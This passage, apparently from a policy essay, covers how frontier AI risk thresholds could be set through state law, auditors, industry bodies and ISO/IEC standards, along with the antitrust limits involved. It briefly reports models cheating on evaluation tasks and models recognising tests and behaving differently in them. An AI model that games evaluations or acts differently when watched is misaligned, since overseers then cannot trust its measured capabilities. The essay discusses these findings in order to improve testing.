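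Nuisance law has no such minimum, and a court can order the defendant to stop or change what it is doing, whereas SB 53 provides only for a fine. But the court decides after the harm has happened how much care would have been enough. American judges have long been willing to find a whole industry's care inadequate. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, though most of the trade didn't carry them either. So a developer can't be sure that matching its competitors' thresholds will protect it, or know in advance what would.

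The suit also shows how hard it is to check a company from outside. Bonta says his subpoenas produced mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen communications. No court has ruled on his allegations, but they are consistent with what Americans for Responsible Innovation predicted a year earlier.

### Borrowing a number from a standard

SB 53 already requires a developer's framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating" national standards, international standards and industry-consensus best practices. This requirement is weak, because a developer that read every relevant standard and adopted none could comply by saying so.

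A standard gains more force if a developer commits to following it in its framework. Breaking the standard then means breaking the framework, and the Attorney General can seek a fine. If INCITS finished its frontier project with a common tier for cyber attack, a company could make that tier legally binding on itself by adding a sentence to its framework. It could later remove the sentence and would have 30 days to explain why.

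The same law contains a stronger mechanism, though only for incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow that document counts as compliant, but it breaks state law if it then fails to meet the document's requirements. Voluntary federal guidance can therefore become enforceable against a developer that chooses to follow it. The legislature could extend this mechanism to thresholds by letting a developer either adopt those in a designated standard or justify its own to the state.

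A law that refers to a standard has to be updated when the standard is revised, because legislators and agencies usually adopt a particular edition. Otherwise a private committee could change the law by revising its document. An agency with rulemaking power can adopt the next edition fairly quickly, while a legislature has to pass another act. California left updates to its legislature. An earlier version of SB 53 gave the Attorney General power to make rules, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, but in the final version the Department of Technology only sends the legislature yearly recommendations. Those recommendations concern which models and companies the law should cover, not how much risk is acceptable. New York's new office is better placed to set a common threshold, if its rulemaking power allows it.

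California may strengthen its AI rules. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom asked four experts for recommendations, which they delivered on 18 November. The group included Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, and Gillian Hadfield, a law and economics scholar. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that under their recommendations the state, rather than the companies, would set baseline standards for every developer. Companies would have to undergo independent testing during training as well as before release, and the state could limit the use of AI to design its own successors. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) adds that developers would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, and that officials could order an emergency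 shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system.

Two years earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a shutdown requirement. Critics called the requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open models. The second objection still holds, since nobody can shut down copies of a model that others have already downloaded. For monitored services, the state would need to decide in advance what counts as an emergency. A published threshold would help both sides there, because a company could anticipate a shutdown order and a judge could check whether officials had grounds for it.

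These are still proposals. The legislature was due back on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers, though he didn't mention baseline standards in his statement. If California adopts the panel's advice on standards, the state will have to choose the numbers that SB 53 left to developers, or take them from a standards body.

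### Auditors who depend on their clients

California also enacted two laws on auditors in September 2026. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that more than 200 researchers and evaluators signed a letter that month in favour of standards for independent evaluators. Nearly 30 countries also backed a joint statement calling for independent evaluation.

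If companies still choose their own thresholds, an honest auditor would certify the second of the three companies above, because its 9 successes are well under its threshold of 25. The auditor can establish whether the 9 is accurate by checking that the tests were long enough, the model performed as well as it could and nobody left out the bad runs. That check is useful because so much depends on a few runs, but it wouldn't oblige the second company to add filters.

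Who pays the evaluators also matters, because they now sign contracts with the companies they examine. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories so that the laboratories keep working with them. METR has still published findings from its work at Anthropic that were awkward for the company. But there are few frontier developers, so an auditor that loses one client can't easily replace it, and the pressure probably grows as auditors come to depend on the work.

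Newsom's panel suggested that the state license auditors, revoke the licences of those that lose their independence or expertise, and consider assigning auditors to companies. Assignment is the strongest of these measures because it removes the auditor's reason to please the client. The state would need staff who understand the tests well enough to choose suitable auditors and notice poor ones, and the EU's AI Office has found such people hard to recruit. The panel would also add a surcharge to audit fees to help fund CalCompute, a planned public computing service. Unless audits are compulsory, the surcharge would make them slightly less attractive.

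### A regulator that the companies run

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by the brokers, that writes rules for its members, inspects them, and can fine, suspend or expel them.

The model is attractive for thresholds because a body staffed by people from the industry could understand the tests and revise a score within months. It would also bind all competitors to the same rules, which matters to a company that fears losing business by acting alone.

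By 15 September OpenAI was saying publicly that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, The Straits Times, 2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported, citing people familiar with the plan, that the three companies hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027, without government oversight. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, but that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. The companies had first wanted federal oversight, but gave that up when a draft executive order failed to win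 enough support inside the Trump administration. The body does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

A body modeled on FINRA but without federal oversight would lack most of what makes FINRA effective. Federal law requires nearly every firm that sells securities to the public to join FINRA, so an expelled firm loses its business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, reviews FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. An AI developer expelled from a purely private body would lose its membership but could keep selling its models. A developer that disliked the rules wouldn't have to join, and Meta's refusal to sign the EU code shows that a large company will stay out when it can.

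The threshold would depend on how the body votes. Suppose three members would each accept a rule requiring filters, but one wants it to apply at 7 successes in 50 attempts, another at 10 and the third at 25. If every member has a veto, the common threshold can be no stricter than 25. A majority vote would give 10. Only a board independent of the members could choose 7. The reports mention well-known candidates for chief executive but don't describe the board, which matters much more. Competitors that agree on when to hold back products also have to consider antitrust law.

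Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said he would prefer an agency created by statute, although his company is part of the plan. An agency could bind unwilling companies, demand documents, and set a threshold that none of the companies likes. But creating one would take an act of Congress, and the present White House prefers self-policing. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation wasn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. They are right that a private body can't replace a public one. A private body could still help engineers work out a common test, so long as an outside authority can then take over the test and make it binding. FINRA works in roughly this way.

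### Pledges, and the price of market access

On 29 September the White House took the lightest approach available. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page accord in which the companies agreed to adopt safety policies with internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, outside evaluation and board oversight. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord is voluntary and that the president described the approach as "self-policing". Each company chooses its own thresholds, and the accord attaches no penalty to them. It may still have some unintended legal effect. If a company publicly promises outside audits and then doesn't hold them, a state attorney general can call the promise misleading, as Bonta has done with OpenAI's assurances about testing.

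OpenAI has asked for more than that. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for national and international standards for frontier AI at the UN Security Council on 23 September, and the company has asked the US government to lead a global effort on standards for systems that improve themselves. Governments would then agree on the threshold, with the United States in the strongest position. But the US government had just declined to oversee a standards body at home, so it seems unlikely to lead one abroad soon.

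In November, Canada, France, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain joined ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral, in the "Paris call for AI safety and security". The companies promised to allow some independent testing, to shut systems down when they go wrong, and to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. The standards don't exist yet, so the signatories will help write any thresholds they have agreed to follow. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments hadn't signed, and BetaKit found it unclear how anyone would enforce the promises.

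Australia planned mandatory standards the same month. Even a country too small to supervise a developer in San Francisco can decide what may be sold to its own people. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr extend this argument to a group of countries in a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). If India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members admitted only models that had passed agreed tests and independent audits, a developer that refused the tests or audits would lose a large part of its revenue. That loss would be a stronger threat than any fine in the American state laws, and Chinese companies would face it too. The approach would work much less well for open-weight models, and it depends on the countries agreeing on what a model has to pass.

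## Why is agreement on thresholds hard to reach?

Countries that want to admit only tested models have to agree on what a model must do to pass, and standards committees exist to reach such agreements. But their rules let a small minority block a proposal. This makes thresholds harder to adopt than procedures, which almost anyone can accept.

### What counts as consensus

The current *Directives* shared by ISO and IEC committees (ISO/IEC, 2026) define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues by any important part of the concerned interests". Unanimity isn't necessary. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it. If they fail, they may still go ahead, and the objector can appeal.

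The national standards bodies then vote on the draft. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Abstentions don't count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments.

The American rules give more weight to who sits on the committee. Under ANSI's *Essential Requirements*, a committee must balance groups such as producers, users and the general public. On a safety standard, no group should normally hold more than a third of the seats. Approval typically requires two-thirds of those voting. The committee must try to resolve every objection and show the unresolved ones to its voting members, who may then change their votes.

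Developing a standard takes time, and AI capabilities can change before it is finished. At their default lengths, the ballots and comment periods for an ISO/IEC standard add up to about nine months, not including drafting (12 weeks on the proposal, 8 on the committee's draft, 12 on the enquiry draft and 6 on the final one). ISO/IEC cancel a project that hasn't reached its final vote after 36 months, with one possible extension of up to a year. AISI's simulated network attack went from having been completed by no models to having been completed by several in well under half the 36-month limit.

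### Why a number is harder to pass than a procedure

Suppose 30 countries, all participating members, vote on a clause that makes filters compulsory once a model succeeds in a set number of 50 simulated attacks. Ten countries will accept a threshold of 7 or fewer, ten will accept anything from 5 to 15, and ten think anything below 20 is too strict. A threshold of 7 gets 20 votes, which meets the two-thirds requirement, but the draft still fails because more than a quarter of the votes are against it. A threshold of 10 gets votes only from the second group, and a threshold of 20 only from the third. All 30 could vote for a clause that requires each developer to set and justify its own threshold, because no country would have to give up its preferred number.

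With a numerical threshold, each company can also see what the standard will require of it. A developer whose model succeeds in 9 of 50 attempts knows that it would need filters under a threshold of 7 but not under a threshold of 10, so it has a strong reason to oppose the lower one. It can easily find a technical argument, since the link between test scores and real harm is too uncertain for anyone to prove that 7 is better than 10.

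### Who may decide how much risk is acceptable

Engineers can work out how often a filter fails, but engineering can't settle how many deaths a society should risk in return for a useful technology, and nobody elected the members of a technical committee to decide that. Largely for this reason, the European draft on risk management leaves the decision to the provider. ISO/IEC's voting rules make agreement harder still, because a vote against a draft may not count unless it comes with technical reasons. A national body that objects only because its public wouldn't tolerate the risk would have to present this moral objection as a technical one to be sure its vote counted.

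Standards committees do judge how much risk is acceptable in ordinary products. In training material for American standards developers, ANSI (2025) suggests that consumers on a committee can "provide insight on acceptable levels of risk", and lists maximum speed and required force among the parts of a standard that would interest them. A committee that sets a maximum speed for a treadmill accepts some injuries so that the machine is more useful.

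That precedent applies only partly to AI. People choose to use a treadmill, and the committee will learn from injury records whether it set the speed too high. The victims of an engineered epidemic might never have used the model that helped cause it, and many would live in countries with no seat on the committee. ANSI has a fund to help consumers take part, but ANSI doesn't require standards developers to pay for their participation, and a few consumer members could hardly represent everyone at risk.

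If the standard leaves out the number, the developer makes the value judgement instead, with less authority than a committee and more to gain from a lax limit. The objection therefore supports having a government set the tolerance rather than leaving it unset.

### Measurements that depend on the scoring

AI testers often get different results when they measure the same capability. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11 hours when attempts in which the model had cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours when they counted as successes. METR didn't consider either figure robust. If a standard had set a threshold at 40 hours, the model would have been far below or far above it, depending only on the scoring rule.

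A standard could settle much of this by fixing the scoring rule in advance. For example, it might require testers to close the loophole the model used and run the task again. If they couldn't, they would report both figures, and the higher one would determine whether safeguards were due. Using the higher figure would cause some false alarms, but it would give developers a reason to fix their tests. ISO/IEC's time limits allow for this kind of work, because they exclude the time laboratories spend comparing results while a committee develops a standard.

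No scoring rule can correct for a model that recognises a test and behaves differently in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Testers can make their tests more realistic, keep some of them secret and compare the results with the model's behaviour after release, but these steps don't show how far a score might understate the model's ability. A committee therefore has to guess at a safety margin. Members who want a strict threshold will ask for a wide margin and the others for a narrow one, so they will disagree about the margin as they did about the threshold.

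### Thresholds that nobody can publish in full

Outsiders can check a threshold only if it is specific. In biology, that could mean naming the steps in producing a pathogen that a model must not make easier. An attacker could use such a list to see which steps experts consider the main obstacles and where a model would help most. If developers or institutes also published the test questions, the questions would end up in training data, and later models might score well from memory.

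Standards bodies cannot easily keep secrets. Transparency and openness are two of the six principles the World Trade Organization uses to decide whether a standard is international, and an ISO/IEC committee has to send its enquiry draft to every national body.

A standard could publish the ability being tested, the scoring rule and the threshold but leave the questions with government institutes, much as schools publish the syllabus and the pass mark but not the exam paper. Developers would then have to trust the institutes. A company whose model crossed the threshold would want to see the questions, and a country without access to them couldn't check the result. Since China isn't a member of the international network of institutes, its developers might reasonably reject a verdict based on questions held in London or Washington.

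Secrecy is less of a problem for tests of cyber attack capability. AISI has publicly described its simulated network, including the number of steps in the attack, and the simulation remained a useful test.

### Competitors who may not follow

Two of the largest developers have written down what they may do if their rivals are less careful. One of them, OpenAI, says it may relax its safeguards, within limits, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but no comparable safeguards.

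Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause whenever the next level's safeguards weren't ready. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A committee that wants to make a threshold a condition of further development would be asking Anthropic to renew a promise it has just withdrawn, unless everyone else made the same promise.

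Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, called competition in AI "pretty ferocious" in August and pointed to new models appearing almost every week, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He meant this as good news for customers.

Developers can sometimes follow one another towards caution as well. Miller (2026) notes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace of development on 12 September, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg responded without endorsing it. A company gives up much less by endorsing a slowdown than by delaying a model, so these endorsements are weak evidence of what the companies would do under pressure.

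A standard could use that willingness by making its threshold conditional. Many treaties take effect only when enough countries have ratified them. A threshold could similarly take effect once the developers of, say, eight of the ten most capable models had adopted it. No company would then risk being the only one to hold back, and everybody could see who was preventing the threshold from taking effect. The condition can't help if the two developers that stay out are the most reckless, or if they publish their models' weights.

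### Antitrust law

Amodei's request that rivals slow down together was close to what antitrust law forbids. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that restrain trade. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, opponents could describe a joint slowdown as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Amodei therefore wrote that the US government would "need to issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

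Ferguson responded on 15 September. Godoy's (2026) *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that he said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek antitrust exemptions while also lobbying for regulation, though he stressed that this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. New rules would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market, and an exemption would let the established companies cooperate behind that barrier. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, who objected on similar grounds to rules written "by a small group of commercially aligned companies".

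Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, and it applies to thresholds as well as to slowdowns. The newsletter aicentral points out in *The “Safety” Cartel* that a company that helps set a threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model clears it. How much this matters depends largely on what the test costs. Fifty runs of AISI's simulated attack cost about $4,250, which would keep nobody out of the market, but a compulsory trial with hundreds of human participants might keep some companies out.

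Whether safety work needs an antitrust exemption is less clear. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's top lobbyist, said his company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver to do so. Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that anyone from a frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. The department was also reportedly considering new guidance. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported that by early October, AI companies had nevertheless asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

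The two sides partly have different kinds of cooperation in mind. In 2014 the FTC and the Justice Department stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats, such as attack signatures. Developers who exchange test methods or ways around their filters could rely on similar reasoning. The statement didn't cover output or strategic plans, so it offers little support for agreements on release dates or the pace of training. A threshold could involve either kind of cooperation. A rule that developers add filters once a model succeeds in at least 7 of 50 attempts is a safety specification that leaves each company free to sell its model, but a rule that they stop training at that point limits what the companies produce, and a court would examine it much more closely.

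A common threshold for safeguards would also have to be a minimum that any company may exceed, because an agreement not to exceed it could break European competition law. The European Commission fined carmakers about a billion dollars for a similar agreement, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir mais le droit de la concurrence*. They had worked together on technology for reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required.

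Formal standards bodies offer the best answer to these worries. *Balance Requirements for Standards Development Organizations* (Baron, Contreras and Larouche, 2021) traces their rules on openness, balance, consensus and appeals partly to antitrust law. These rules make a threshold hard to pass, but they also help protect it from the charge that a few large companies arranged it. A private group of developers, such as the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would have to adopt similar rules or accept more legal risk.

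A lawsuit already accuses leading developers of coordinating to slow AI development, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). In mid-November, contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) were still debating whether existing antitrust law is enough or the agencies need to issue clearer guidance.

### Governments that want different things

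The US federal government relies on voluntary promises. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported, and under the accord he signed that month each company chooses its own thresholds. In June, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had asked for Trump's executive order to go further and require tests for cyber attack, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

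The EU has binding duties and fines, but it lets each company set its own tiers and judges them afterwards. The EU is also unlikely to welcome a limit that companies negotiate among themselves. Its top antitrust official argued in September that competition in AI reduces risk, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

China's government has written binding rules for particular services, such as the rules on human-like chatbots that took effect in July. But the Chinese red and yellow lines for frontier models are voluntary, and came from a laboratory, a social enterprise and a developer. China also has a different commercial interest, because several of its leading developers publish their models' weights. A threshold above which a company may offer its model only through a monitored service would change very little for OpenAI, which already sells its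 strongest models that way. If it had applied to Kimi K3, Moonshot AI would have had to change its whole approach to releasing the model.

After a summit in September, the United States and China announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, Reuters reported, though they call the dialogue by different names. The channel will raise the threshold problem on a small scale, because each side has to decide which incidents are serious enough to report.

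An international committee could outvote both the United States and China, because each national body has one vote. This would achieve little if those countries, where most frontier developers are based, then ignored the result. But governments don't have to agree on everything in a standard. ISO and IEC members may adopt an international standard as their own, so the United States, China and European countries could all use the same test and attach different consequences to its results.

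### Partial solutions

A committee could standardise the measurement first. It would specify the simulated attack, the number of runs, the token budget and the treatment of cheating, but leave out the pass mark. It could do this without judging how much risk is acceptable, and members could exchange the technical details with little antitrust risk. If one company required filters once a model reached 7 successes and another at 25, and both used the same test, outsiders could immediately see which was stricter. But each company would still set its own threshold, so the pressure from less careful rivals would remain. The problem of models that recognise tests would remain too. Companies could also use an unfinished testing standard as a reason to put off discussing thresholds for years.

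Provisional thresholds would address the slow pace of the process and make mistakes less harmful. ISO/IEC already publish documents suited to such thresholds.

| Document | Votes needed to publish | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| International Standard | Two-thirds of participating members who vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes against | Review within five years, then renewable |
| Technical Specification, for subjects still developing | Two-thirds of participating members who vote | Review within five years, then renewable |
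| Publicly Available Specification, for urgent needs | A simple majority of participating members who vote | At most six years, then conversion or withdrawal |

In the example with 30 countries, the threshold of 7 failed as an International Standard with 20 votes in favour and 10 against, but the same votes would pass it as either of the other documents. A committee may set an expiry of less than six years, and two years would suit a cyber threshold much better. It can also start from a document that an outside organisation has already published, which would help if developers finished a common test of their own.

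However, when a Publicly Available Specification expires, opponents of its threshold can get rid of the threshold by blocking agreement on a successor. A Technical Specification with an early review date avoids this, because it stays in force until the committee withdraws it. ISO/IEC also allow competing specifications on the same subject, so a company might find a laxer one to follow. Choosing a provisional number is also still a value judgement, which a bare majority would now make.

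Governments could make that judgement instead, by setting the tolerance and leaving the tests to standards bodies. The Berkeley researchers and SaferAI recommend roughly this. It would remove the objection that engineers have no mandate, and most of the antitrust problem, because companies would be obeying a public limit rather than agreeing on one among themselves. The limit would also bind competitors within each country. But it wouldn't resolve differences between governments, and the present US administration doesn't want to set the tolerance.

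The committee would also end up making part of the value judgement, because it would have to decide which test score corresponds to the government's limit. Risk estimates vary so widely that a cautious committee might choose 4 successes in 50 and a relaxed one 25. The government would have to specify how confident the committee must be, which is as much a political choice as the limit itself.

The remaining option is a common floor for one kind of danger, and cyber attack is the obvious candidate. Researchers have a test for it that they can describe in public, incidents to check their estimates against, and evidence from several companies' models. A narrow floor would also give governments and companies less to disagree about. The United States, the EU and China all have networks to protect, and developers could still set stricter thresholds. The members would still have to choose a numerical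 threshold and revise it often. A floor for cyber attack would leave biological weapons and automated AI research to each company's own policy. Secrecy is the greater obstacle for biology. For automated research, even METR and Anthropic have found it hard to agree on whether a model has crossed the threshold.
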